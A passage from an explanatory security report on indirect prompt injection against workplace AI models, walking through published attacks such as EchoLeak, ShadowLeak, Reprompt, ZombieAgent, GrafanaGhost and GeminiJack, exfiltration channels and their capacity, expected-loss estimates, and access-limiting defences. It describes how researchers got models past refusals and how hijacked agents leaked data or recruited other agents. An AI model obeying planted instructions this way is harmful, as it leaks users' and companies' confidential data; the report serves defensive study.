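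3. The employee asks Copilot about one of those topics. Copilot puts the email into the model's context along with internal documents.

4. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the address of an image. The email also asks the reader not to refer to it, "for compliance reasons", so the answer does not cite it.

5. Microsoft's software checks the answer for outside links and images. It removes those in the usual Markdown notation but misses a less common notation that produces the same result.

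6. The browser tries to load the image. Copilot's Content Security Policy would block a request to the attacker's server, so the image address points to a Microsoft Teams service that the policy allows. That service fetches outside content on request. The browser passes it the attacker's address, with the stolen data inside, and the service requests that address.

The browser obeyed its policy, since it contacted only a Microsoft server. The Teams service then relayed the data to the attacker.

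Ravia's team had built weaker versions first. One displayed a link that the employee had to click. Another relayed the request through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents, but required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams version required neither step, so the researchers called it "zero-click", although the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume only that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally during normal work.

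The second step would be easier for an attacker who writes to logs. Someone who plants text by causing a checkout error, for example, can expect an engineer to ask about checkout errors. The EchoLeak attacker could not know what the employee would ask, so the email had to cover many topics.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the complete fix to May and the public disclosure to 11 June. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Before then, as far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Aim Security reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

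Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection against a live AI product. "Real-world" here means that researchers demonstrated it on a product in use, not that criminals used it. The claim is doubtful because Rehberger had reported a zero-click leak in ChatGPT two years earlier. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia claims more narrowly, and more defensibly, that in earlier attacks either the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious material or the attacker could take only certain data.

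EchoLeak got past an injection filter, a link remover and a Content Security Policy by using a different gap in each. Ravia argues that defenders should instead look for a feature common to such attacks, which he calls an "LLM scope violation", where text from outside the company causes the model to use the company's own data. In EchoLeak, the email instructed the model to take secrets from other documents, which an outsider's email should not do. Aim Security sells a product based on this idea.

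### SearchLeak

When Ravia described EchoLeak in 2025, he published the list of servers from which Copilot's page could load images. The list had about 30 entries, including Bing. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* described an attack that used Bing to relay stolen data, much as EchoLeak had used Teams.

SearchLeak began with a link rather than an email for Copilot to find. Copilot's search page accepts a question as part of its address, so a link can open the page with a question already filled in. The attacker put instructions in place of the question and sent the link to an employee. When the employee clicked it, Copilot treated the instructions as if the employee had typed them. Ordinary filters for dangerous links were unlikely to block the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft site.

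In the demonstration, Copilot found an email whose title contained a login code and wrote that title into an image address. Microsoft's software converted images in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the conversion. That request went to Bing's image search, which used Microsoft's servers to contact the attacker's address.

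The attack required the user to click once, but not to ask the assistant anything. Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June, according to The Next Web, and has patched it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports lower numerical scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Varonis describes only its own demonstration and doesn't mention any real attacks that used the flaw.

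SearchLeak's entry point may not exist in a telemetry assistant, but the timing problem could arise in any assistant that displays answers as the model writes them. Varonis recommends removing dangerous content before the browser displays it, and checking whether any allowed server will fetch an address supplied by somebody else.

### Pages that the assistant's server fetches

When an assistant that runs on its maker's servers opens a web page, the request comes from those servers and never passes through the user's browser or company network. Radware's *ShadowLeak* demonstrated this kind of leak in 2025. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends up to half an hour reading sources before writing a report. Users could connect the feature to Gmail.

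The attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim asked for research on the day's emails, Deep Research read the attacker's email and another containing an employee's name and home address. It then opened a page on the attacker's server, with those details in the URL. The victim did not have to click anything, and nothing about the page request appeared on screen.

The researchers' first several attempts failed. Deep Research refused direct requests to send personal details to an outside address, and it searched for suspicious addresses instead of opening them. The researchers succeeded by having the model encode the details before making the request, so the software handling the request received only a meaningless string. Radware reports that the final version worked every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many it ran.

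Radware considers leaks from the server more dangerous than leaks through images for four reasons. The request is invisible to both the customer's security tools and the user. The assistant also acts as a trusted go-between, so the leak looks like normal use of its tools. Finally, products often restrict images to known sites, whereas the researchers found no comparable limit on the pages Deep Research could open. The Record quotes the researchers as saying that business customers would find such attacks "nearly impossible to detect". Radware sells protection against these attacks, but its point about security tools follows from where the request starts. If the shop uses a hosted assistant, its firewall will have no record of the pages the assistant opened, so its investigators would need the vendor's logs.

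Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware doesn't mention any real attacks that used the flaw.

### Link previews in chat programs

When somebody posts a link, chat programs such as Slack and Telegram often fetch the page to display its title and a picture. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that this preview sends the same kind of request as a click. If an assistant posts a link containing private data, the data can reach the linked site before anybody reads the message.

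PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an assistant that people can message through chat programs, could leak data through link previews with its default Telegram settings. Switching off previews stopped the leak. Willison (2024), summarizing earlier work by Rehberger, noted that Slack also lets an app turn off previews for the messages it posts.

Many companies let staff question an assistant in the chat program where engineers often discuss outages. The program that displays an answer determines which web requests the answer triggers. A company could block outside images on its dashboards and still leak data when the same assistant answers in Slack.

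Some assistants also preview web addresses for the model to read, which gives an attacker another way to inject instructions. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested this in a controlled setup on local machines. The attack caused unintended outbound requests in about 89% of runs, while the answers shown to the user looked normal. The control runs produced no false positives. A company that reviews only its assistant's answers, and not its network traffic, could miss such a leak.

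### Pages that send back the next instruction

The reply to an image request goes to the browser and never reaches the model, so the attacker gets only the data specified in the original instruction. When an assistant fetches a page, however, the page's text enters the model's context. The attacker writes that text and can use it to give the model further instructions.

Varonis' *Reprompt* demonstrated this on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. The attack began, like SearchLeak, with a genuine Microsoft link that contained instructions. The exchange then continued without the victim:

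1. The victim clicked the link, and Copilot requested a page from the attacker's server with the victim's username in the address.
2. The page told Copilot to send the victim's local time to a second address.
3. The second page asked for the victim's location, and the third for everything Copilot had learned about the victim.
4. The fourth page asked for a summary of the victim's last conversation with Copilot.

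Copilot had a safeguard that removed private data from web addresses, but it covered only the first request. The researchers got past it by telling Copilot to do everything twice. Closing the Copilot tab did not end the attack, because the victim's session remained active.

Varonis says that the attacker's server can base each question on the earlier answers. For example, it could detect that the victim works in a particular industry and request more sensitive details. The exchange Varonis published looks like a fixed sequence, so it shows that pages can deliver new instructions but not that a server adapted them to a particular victim. Adapting them would not be difficult, since the server receives each answer before it sends the next page.

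This would be particularly useful against a telemetry assistant, because an outsider rarely knows which data sources a company has connected. At the shop, the attacker could use the planted log line to request only a list of data sources. Once the list arrived, the attacker could use their own page to request the customer database by name.

It also makes an investigation harder. Varonis observes that investigators cannot tell from the first prompt what the attacker took, because the later instructions came from the server. An investigator at the shop who found the planted log line would face the same problem and would need a record of every page the assistant fetched, including the text that came back.

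In January, *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Microsoft had patched the flaw. Varonis does not mention any real-world use of the attack and says it did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Five months later, SearchLeak used the same kind of link against those customers.

### How much data a request can carry

Suppose an address has room for 2,000 characters of data, and the attacker encodes the data with 64 different characters, such as capital and small letters, the ten digits and two symbols. Each character then carries 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64, so the address carries 2,000 × 6 = 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes.

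At that rate, sending 100,000 bytes takes 67 requests. If each of the shop's customer records takes up 100 bytes, that is 1,000 customers. A 40-character API key fits in a single request, so a limit on the number of requests can slow the theft of a database but does little to protect a key.

These figures are upper limits, because the model has to copy the data correctly and carry out every request. An attacker may also split data into smaller pieces, so that no single request looks suspicious to software that checks them one at a time. In *Silent Egress*, splitting the data made the attack less reliable, reducing Leak@1, one measure of successful leakage, by 73%.

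A request can carry information even if the address contains no private data. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to open addresses only as it had received them, with nothing added, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains. In *ZombieAgent*, Radware describes how it got around this rule.

The attacker's email listed 37 complete web addresses, one for each letter of the alphabet, one for each digit and one for a space. The email included instructions for ChatGPT to find some private data and spell it out by opening the matching addresses in order. To send "cat", ChatGPT would open the addresses for C, A and T. It opened each address exactly as written, so it didn't break the rule against altering them. The attacker reconstructed the data from the order of the requests.

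A choice among *N* equally likely addresses carries log₂ *N* bits, or about 5.2 bits when *N* is 37. At one character per request, a 40-character key takes 40 requests and a 100,000-character text takes 100,000, about 1,500 times as many as writing the text into addresses directly. This method is much better suited to stealing keys and passwords than whole databases.

None of the 37 addresses represents a capital letter, so ChatGPT had to convert everything to lower case. A key made of lower-case letters and digits is unaffected. A random 40-character key that also includes capitals contains about 34 letters, and the attacker would have to work out which were capitals, with about 2³⁴, or 17 billion, possibilities. An attacker could avoid this problem by listing another 26 addresses for the capitals.

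To keep the characters in order, Radware also made a separate version of each address for every position in the block. A block of ten characters then needs 360 addresses to cover all the letters and digits.

The user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. Radware also tried a version that used images in the user's browser, but found it less reliable and easier to block than requests from OpenAI's servers.

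A slow method is more useful to an attacker who has plenty of time. In another version of ZombieAgent, the victim shared a file containing hidden instructions, and ChatGPT saved them in its memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. From then on, before answering any message, ChatGPT read an email from the attacker and followed the instructions in it. The attacker could presumably change those instructions by sending a new email. Radware reported the ZombieAgent flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware doesn't mention any real attacks that used them.

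Anthropic's Claude has a stricter rule. Its page-fetching tool opens only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned, so it would not open addresses listed in an attacker's email. Willison (2026), who had admired this design, reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it and got Claude to leak private data.

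## Why wide access and outbound requests together enlarge the damage

In April 2026, Noma Security described GrafanaGhost, an attack on the assistant in Grafana, an observability product. The attack combined text from an outsider, wide access to company data and a request for an external image. Grafana Labs fixed a flaw that Noma reported, but the two companies disagree about how much the attack depended on the user.

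### GrafanaGhost, step by step

CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* and SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* describe roughly this chain:

1. The attacker crafts a web address that points to outside material and gets it into a log entry that Grafana processes. This does not require a Grafana login. Noma said an attacker could guess the right path for any company that uses Grafana.
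2. A user does something with the log entry, and the assistant reads the attacker's hidden instructions.
3. The instructions tell the model to display an image and put company data in its address. The model recognised Noma's first attempts as an attack and refused. The researchers then found a keyword that made it treat the instructions as legitimate.
4. Grafana's software checks the image address, because it should block images from outside sites. It wrongly accepts the address as internal.
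5. The browser requests the image from the attacker's server, and the data goes with the request.

The address check failed because two programs read the same address differently. According to Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection*, the researchers wrote the address in an old shorthand. Grafana's check treated it as a location on the company's own site, while the browser treated it as an outside server. Such a check is reliable only if it interprets every address the same way as the program that makes the request.

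Accounts differ on where the attacker's text was. Grafana Labs refers to instructions in logs, but daily.dev's summary of a Dark Reading article places them on web pages the attacker controls. This matters to a company choosing a defence, because keeping the assistant away from outside pages would not stop instructions in the logs.

### Whether users had to insist

Noma said the theft required "zero user interaction" and happened in the background. Joe McManus, who heads information security at Grafana Labs, disputes this. He says a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the malicious instructions, even after the assistant had pointed them out. According to daily.dev, Noma insists that the attack took fewer than two steps and that the user saw no warning.

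An attack that takes fewer than two steps could still take one, and SecurityWeek describes this attack as starting when a user interacts with a log entry. So "zero-click" fits only in the loose sense that researchers used for EchoLeak, where the victim still had to ask an ordinary question. The main disagreement is about whether the assistant warned the user and whether the user had to insist.

Hackread's article includes a demonstration video from Noma. The video can show that the attack worked at least once, but not how often it worked or what happened in unpublished runs. Better evidence would be the complete conversation and the time at which the image request reached Noma's server, along with the product version, its settings and the number of runs. This could show whether the request arrived after one ordinary question and no warning, in which case Grafana Labs is wrong, or only after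 the user had overruled a warning, in which case Noma is wrong.

Grafana Labs worked with Noma to validate the findings, so both companies may have such records. Both accounts may also be accurate, since a model can issue a warning in one run and not in the next. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test on the hosted service now that Grafana Labs has patched it.

Outside commentary also leaves unclear whether the attack needed user interaction. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE (2026) in April that such attacks needed none. By May, in *The Ghost in Your AI Stack*, Varadarajan (2026) had accepted Grafana Labs' point that a user had to instruct the assistant. Later that month, The CyberWire's *Ghosted by Grafana* (2026) still described an attack without user interaction in its notes for an interview with Noma's lead researcher.

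Bradley Smith, a security executive at BeyondTrust, told SecurityWeek that the danger depends on how a company has set up Grafana, including whether it has enabled the AI features and controls outbound traffic. A company can assess its own assistant in the same way without knowing who is right about GrafanaGhost.

### A model of the expected loss

A simple model multiplies three probabilities by the value of the data:

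```
expected confidential loss =
    chance that the assistant reads the injection
  × chance that it follows the injection, having read it
  × chance that a request gets out, once it tries to send one
  × value of what it can read
```

The value of the data is how much the company would lose if an outsider obtained it. Noma and Grafana Labs disagree about how likely the assistant was to follow the planted text. If users had to overrule a warning several times first, the assistant would rarely have followed it, and the expected loss would be much lower than Noma implies.

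The model multiplies the value of the connected data by the chance that a request gets out, so wide access and open egress make each other worse. If a company connects data worth ten times as much, its expected loss rises tenfold. If it also makes a request ten times as likely to get out, the loss rises a hundredfold. The model is also consistent with Willison's lethal trifecta, since removing any one of his three conditions makes the product zero.

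Blast radius is a different measure because it does not account for how likely the harm is, and it includes harm other than lost data. A company with a low expected loss could still decide that it cannot accept the worst case.

### The shop's chance of a leak

Suppose the online shop's staff ask the assistant 1,000 questions a month, and an attacker has planted enough text in the public error log that one question in five brings some of it into the model's context. The model is then exposed to the planted text 200 times a month. Suppose also that it follows the text in 1% of those exposures and that nothing restricts its outgoing requests.

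If each of the 200 exposures in a month has an independent 1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak that month is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. The shop then installs a policy gate that lets 5% of the attempts out. The chance per exposure falls to 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and the monthly chance falls to 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Over a year, with 2,400 exposures, the chance of at least one leak would still be 70%.

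Reducing the assistant's access from 20 data sources to 2 limits how much the attacker can take. It does not change these percentages if the public error log is one of the two, because the assistant still reads the planted text just as often.

If a leak would cost the shop $100,000 for each of the three sources with customer records, $50,000 for each of the two with stray credentials, and $1,000 for each of the other 15, a leak from all 20 would cost $415,000. The table assumes that one successful attack takes everything the assistant can read and that stealing the same data again costs the shop nothing more.

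| What the assistant can read | Value of the data | Expected monthly loss, no gate | Expected monthly loss, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 sources | $415,000 | $359,000 | $39,500 |
| Error log and one customer database | $101,000 | $87,500 | $9,600 |
| Error log and checkout metrics | $2,000 | $1,700 | $190 |

The gate alone reduces the loss about ninefold. Removing 18 sources but keeping a customer database reduces it about fourfold, and combining this with the gate reduces it 37-fold. The number of sources alone is a poor guide to the loss, since the last two rows both have two sources but their losses differ by a factor of 50.

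The dollar figures in the first two rows are probably too high, because a single request can carry a key but not a whole database.

The 1% follow rate is an assumption, but measurements on real injections fall on either side of it. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) collected injections from public websites and ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages. The models followed the injections in up to 8% of trials when given pages as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page structure was intact. Most of those injections were crude. Shah's attacks, which imitated real log entries, had hijack rates from 0% to 86%, depending on the model.

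The shop's monthly chance of a leak depends heavily on this rate:

| Follow rate | No gate | Gate that lets 5% out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 33% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 87% | 9.5% |
| 8% | Almost 100% | 55% |

A better model helps, but a shop with no gate would still have a one-in-three chance of a leak each month even if its model followed planted text only once in 500 exposures.

### What remains without egress

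If the assistant can't send any requests out, the expected loss of confidential data is zero. An attacker can still influence what the assistant tells staff, for example by having it describe a break-in as routine traffic. If the assistant can change systems, the attacker can also use it to do damage.

Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, collected examples of both from live websites for *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One page contained a command to delete files from what looks like a backup folder. Another claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. A similar claim in an error log might get an assistant to refuse to discuss an attack, without any data leaving the company.

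Blocking an assistant's web access is also not enough to guarantee that data stays inside the company. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* describes three flaws that the security company Cato found in Microsoft's assistant, which Microsoft has since patched. In one of them, Copilot wrote stolen data into a link inside a document and saved the document to the company's file storage. A Microsoft service that inspects saved files then visited the link. An assistant that can only write internal files may therefore still leak data if another program opens those files and follows their links.

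A shared internal service can have the same effect. ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers, which have no direct internet access but could reach an internal store of software packages. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the security company Check Point found that one account's container could leave text in that store for another account's container to read. In its demonstration, the victim's ChatGPT read instructions from the store and left the victim's email data there for the attacker to collect. OpenAI has closed this route.

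### What remains without private data

An assistant without access to confidential data can still make requests on an attacker's behalf. Sewani found a page with instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, including the address and each button to press. An agent would need permission to make payments to follow them, but not access to private records.

Attackers can also waste a company's resources. In a search of the public web, Google found a site that tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading because it sends endless text. If the shop's assistant fetched such a page during an outage, the engineer might wait a long time for an answer.

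At the shop, an attacker could also use the assistant to show engineers a link to a fake login page, or to send many requests to another company's website so that the traffic appeared to come from the shop or its vendor.

These harms are usually smaller than the loss of a customer database, but because of them a company cannot ignore outbound requests even when an assistant reads only public information.

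### Why attempts are not independent

The 87% figure is calculated as if each exposure were a separate draw with the same odds. An average follow rate of 1% could mean that every wording works once in 100 exposures, or that one wording in 100 works every time and the rest never work.

In that all-or-nothing case, an attacker who plants one randomly chosen wording 200 times has a 1% chance of any success, while one who plants 200 different wordings has an 87% chance that at least one works. Once the attacker finds a wording that works, reusing it raises the follow rate from 1% to 100%.

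Real models probably fall between these extremes, but attackers learn from refusals. Noma's researchers studied how Grafana's model handled different inputs until they found the keyword that worked. Cato reported that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed the same instruction when it was presented as a routine business requirement. In both cases a refusal led to a better attempt, so the refusals were little help in predicting what would happen next.

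The gate's 5% is even less like a random draw, because a policy gate normally returns the same result for the same request. If it lets out one attempt in 20, it probably has a gap that one kind of request in 20 happens to fit. An attacker who knows about the gap can use it for every request, which raises the shop's monthly chance of a leak from 9.5% back to 87%.

Cato found such a gap in Copilot. As in EchoLeak, Microsoft's limit on image addresses covered only the browser, so the researchers had Teams fetch the image instead.

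Multiplying the failure rates of several defences is also misleading. If three defences each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one in 1,000 would get past all of them. CyberScoop reports that Grafana's address check, model guardrails and content security controls all failed when Noma attacked them in sequence. Noma studied each defence and revised its attack before moving to the next, so defences that rarely fail against ordinary attacks would not have stopped it.

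The model is useful for comparing two designs against the same attacker, but the shop should not read 9.5% as a forecast. The value term is more dependable than the probabilities. If ordinary software prevents the assistant from reading a database, a better-worded attack will not get the data out through the assistant.

### Records that reveal more together

The $415,000 total comes from pricing each of the shop's sources separately. An attacker who can link two sources may do more harm than two unrelated thieves who each take one.

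Suppose one of the shop's customer databases lists purchases by customer number, and another lists names and home addresses under the same numbers. A burglar with both could see that customer 48213 bought an expensive watch and look up where that customer lives. With only one of the databases, the burglar would be missing either the address or the purchase.

If *V*(A) and *V*(B) are the costs of losing each source alone, the cost of losing both is *V*(A) + *V*(B) + *J*, where *J* is the extra harm from joining them. Suppose losing each database costs $100,000 and the join adds $150,000, for a total of $350,000. Removing the addresses from the assistant's data scope then saves the shop $250,000, because it prevents both the $100,000 loss of the addresses and the $150,000 harm from the join.

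Two sources form one pair, four form six, and twenty form 190. Most pairs have nothing useful in common, and *J* can be negative, since a second copy of a customer list adds little for someone who already has the first. But shared identifiers are common in telemetry because engineers deliberately add them to follow a customer's request from system to system. The same user number can appear in an error log, an error report and the customer database.

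An assistant that answers questions across sources can also match records for an attacker. Without it, a thief would have to steal two databases, work out how they are organised and find the matching rows. The assistant can look up those rows and send only the result, which takes fewer requests than sending both databases.

Leaked credentials can extend the harm beyond the data the assistant can read. One of the shop's logs might contain a key, and another might show which system accepts it. If the attacker can reach that system from the internet, they can log in directly and copy data the assistant never had permission to read. The policy gate would not check the attacker's traffic, because that traffic does not pass through the assistant.

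Demonstrations on other products confirm that one assistant can leak from several stores. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attacker's server receiving both Jira tickets and documents from Confluence, Atlassian's product for shared pages, despite a control that restricts web search for the whole organisation. TechRadar's article on the Check Point attack reports that the data at risk in ChatGPT grows with every app the user connects. Neither quantifies the extra harm from linking records, so the shop would have to estimate it from what its own sources contain.

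### Injection outside research

GrafanaGhost, the Copilot flaws and the Rovo attack were all demonstrations by security companies. Grafana Labs says that no data leaked from its cloud service and that it has no evidence anyone exploited GrafanaGhost. Cato found no evidence that anyone had used its Copilot attacks.

Google looked for injections that others were attempting by searching Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It first used software to find pages with known injection phrases, then used its Gemini model to check whether the text was part of the page's ordinary content, and finally had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI tools away.

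Google reported in April 2026 that a small number of the prompt injections it found aimed to steal data, and that these were less sophisticated. The example it published was a website author's experiment. Google did not find significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gave no totals, so the increase could represent very few pages.

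Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 of 24.8 million websites, or about one site in 87,000. The sites' own operators wrote 80.6% of the injections, often to control or detect AI crawlers. Outsiders supplied the rest, mostly through content such as job postings, with only 220 in comments and other user posts. Text that outsiders put on someone else's site is the closest comparison to an attack through logs, and it made up a small share of an already rare problem.

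Operators had placed 5,408 of the injections in response headers, the technical information that a web server sends with a page. A company that logs responses from other sites could therefore record an injection even if nobody had targeted the company.

Sewani's more alarming report, also from April, concludes from ten injections on live sites that attackers are actively using the method and that a real-world action follows in every case. However, it does not identify an assistant that carried out any of the instructions. Forcepoint sells protection against these attacks. One of the more serious examples asks for a secret API key but also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the term hacking contests use for the answer to a puzzle, so it may have been part of a game.

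Sewani also takes the repeated wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found repetition too, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases, but some of it has innocent explanations. One template appeared on 1,463 pages from just two sites.

Neither Google nor Sewani names a company that lost data. Their findings suggest that few criminals were seriously attacking AI tools through public web pages in early 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about attacks through telemetry. Company logs are private, so nobody can scan them from outside, and an attacker can plant text in a chosen company's logs at any time. A theft could also go unnoticed. Sasi Levi, who led Noma's research, told CyberScoop that an outgoing request of this kind looks like normal AI behaviour to anyone watching.

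Tenet's research with false Sentry errors is the closest thing to a real-world success against telemetry. Criminals have since shown interest. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing injection tools to target AI agents, which is evidence of preparation but doesn't confirm a theft.

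## Limiting what the assistant can read

A company can use ordinary permissions to limit what an assistant can read, and these apply no matter how an attacker words an instruction. Most products start by giving the assistant the same permissions as the person asking. This stops employees from using the assistant to open records they aren't allowed to see, but it doesn't limit the assistant to the data needed to answer the question.

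### Inherited permissions

At the online shop, a senior engineer can open all 20 data sources, so the engineer's assistant can too, even for a question that needs only four. Junior staff may have nearly as much access. Datadog says all three of its standard roles, including the read-only one, let people read everything except individually restricted resources.

These permissions limit what the assistant can read, but an outsider can use all of that access through the assistant. This is the confused-deputy problem that David C described. An outsider with no account at the shop can plant text in its error log. If the assistant follows that text, its queries run with the engineer's permissions. The permission check approves them because it checks who is using the assistant, not who wrote the instruction.

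One remedy is to give the assistant its own account. Microsoft recommends connecting its operations agent to Datadog through a service account with narrowly scoped keys. But the agent then has the same access whoever uses it, and Datadog's *Data Access Control* warns that anyone who can use an agent may see restricted data that it returns.

Requiring both permissions avoids both problems. The assistant can then read a record only if the person asking is allowed to read it and the company has approved it for the assistant. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* describes a control that limits an agent to roles that are both assigned to the user and on an approved list. *MCP Server* (Perera, 2026) announced a similar control at the analytics company Amplitude, which lets administrators restrict what assistants can read in each project without changing what people can read.

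### When one agent asks another

Companies use ServiceNow's software to track support requests, and its AI agents can recruit one another for tasks they cannot finish alone. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, used this feature to read a ticket that his test account could not open:

1. Costello created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. This user submitted a ticket with instructions for AI agents in its description.
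2. An administrator's request led an agent to read the ticket. AppOmni describes this agent as able to read and summarise tickets.
3. The agent followed the instructions and recruited a second agent, which could also create and update records.
4. The second agent copied the contents of a private ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. No data had to leave ServiceNow, so blocking outside web requests would not have helped. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records out and to give a user administrator rights.

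An administrator who checked only the first agent's tools would have underestimated how much an attack could affect, because that agent could recruit others. By default, the language model supported this recruiting, and ServiceNow put agents published to the same channel on one team and made each of them visible to the rest.

The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello saying this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under the default settings. ServiceNow agreed that the system was working as designed. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello told AdExchanger that only human approval would fix the problem. His report also recommends splitting agents into small teams, which limits the damage without requiring approval for each step.

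Role masking, which Chen lists in ServiceNow's December 2025 release, would remove administrator rights that an agent does not need. But it might not have stopped the copying, because an agent that reads and updates tickets needs a role that allows both.

Shah and Kathrotia propose a check on delegation. When one agent passes work to another, ordinary software, with no model involved, confirms that the first agent has every permission it passes on. An agent that could only read tickets could not have another agent update one for it. The check would also block much of the legitimate work that ServiceNow built the feature for, since agents delegate work because other agents can do things they cannot.

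### Removing secrets before storage

The earliest place to limit access is the software that writes and collects logs. It can delete passwords, login tokens and card numbers before the logs reach the observability platform. Datadog notes that this reduces the need for access rules later. It also protects against careless employees and stolen accounts, as well as assistants hijacked by prompt injection.

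Redaction software can remove only the secrets it detects. A card number has a known length and format, but a password that a customer typed into the wrong box looks like any other word. If the shop logs 10,000 login tokens a month and its filter catches 99% of them, 100 remain, and an attacker may need only one. Redaction also leaves planted instructions in place, because they contain no secrets.

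Deleting every customer number would make faults harder to trace, so the shop could replace each number with a code computed from it using a secret key. The same customer always gets the same code, but someone who steals the log cannot turn the codes back into customer numbers without the key. If the customer database uses the same codes, though, an attacker who can read both can still match log entries to customer records.

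The developers of each service have to maintain the redaction rules, because they know when a new feature starts recording a new kind of secret. A central team can run the filter but will not hear about every new field.

### Separate stores, and GeminiJack

The shop can also keep its public-facing logs separate from its customer records and prevent any single task from reading both. Storing them in different databases achieves little if the assistant can read both while answering one question.

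GeminiJack, an attack on Google's workplace assistant Gemini Enterprise, exploited the assistant's access to many data sources at once. The assistant used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a company's documents and puts relevant ones into the model's context. An administrator chose the data sources once, and the assistant could then draw on all of them for every later question, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

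The attacker shared a document or sent an email or calendar invitation containing instructions. When an employee ran a related search, the assistant retrieved the attacker's text, searched the employee's email, calendar and documents for whatever the attacker had specified, and put the results in an image address. The attacker could choose a different subject from the one the employee had asked about.

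Noma Security, which found the flaw, reported it to Google in June 2025. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* dates the fix to November. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval systems and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a tool for building search services that had shared some of its components. Noma says the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content. But its lead researcher told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, so outsiders cannot tell whether a single question now reaches fewer data stores. If it still reaches all of them, another successful injection could expose just as much. *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the flaw as a hazard because nobody had reported harm.

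Separation depends on outsiders' text staying on one side. Customers write parts of their own records, such as delivery notes, so a customer database can also contain an injection. An assistant that can read only that database could not combine it with other sources, but it could still leak the database itself.

Datadog administrators can separate data by tag, a label such as the name of the service that produced a record. A "Restricted Dataset" covers records with particular tags, and only chosen teams, roles or agents can read it. This depends on every service team tagging its data correctly. By default, anyone with ordinary permissions can read records that aren't in a Restricted Dataset, so a developer who forgets to tag a new service leaves its logs readable by all of them. Administrators can reverse the default for each type of telemetry, but then the same mistake hides the logs from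 people who need them.

### Credentials for one incident

When an engineer investigates an outage, software can issue the assistant a temporary credential for that incident. At the shop, the credential might cover the checkout service's records from 10:30 to 11:15 and expire after an hour. Without the limit on which records it covers, the assistant could have access to five years of logs until the credential expired.

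A short-lived credential that covers only the affected service and the period of the incident stops an assistant hijacked by prompt injection from searching unrelated services and old records. It is also of little use to someone who steals it the next day. It does not protect the records of the incident itself, and an attacker who caused the incident will know roughly which service and period the credential covers.

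The engineer or the incident system must choose which service's telemetry the assistant can read, because planted text could influence the model's choice. Redpanda, which sells software for connecting agents to data, offers a similar restriction for Sentry. An administrator can enter one organisation's name, and Redpanda then rejects any request that specifies a different one.

Some credentials that look narrow restrict only the type of action. Sentry notes that a personal token with permission to manage releases can create them for any project in the organisation. A company should therefore check which records a credential covers as well as which actions it allows.

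The team that runs the observability platform would have to maintain the system that issues credentials. The team would also need an accurate list of which data sources belong to which service, and that list changes whenever developers reorganise the software.

### Row caps and aggregates

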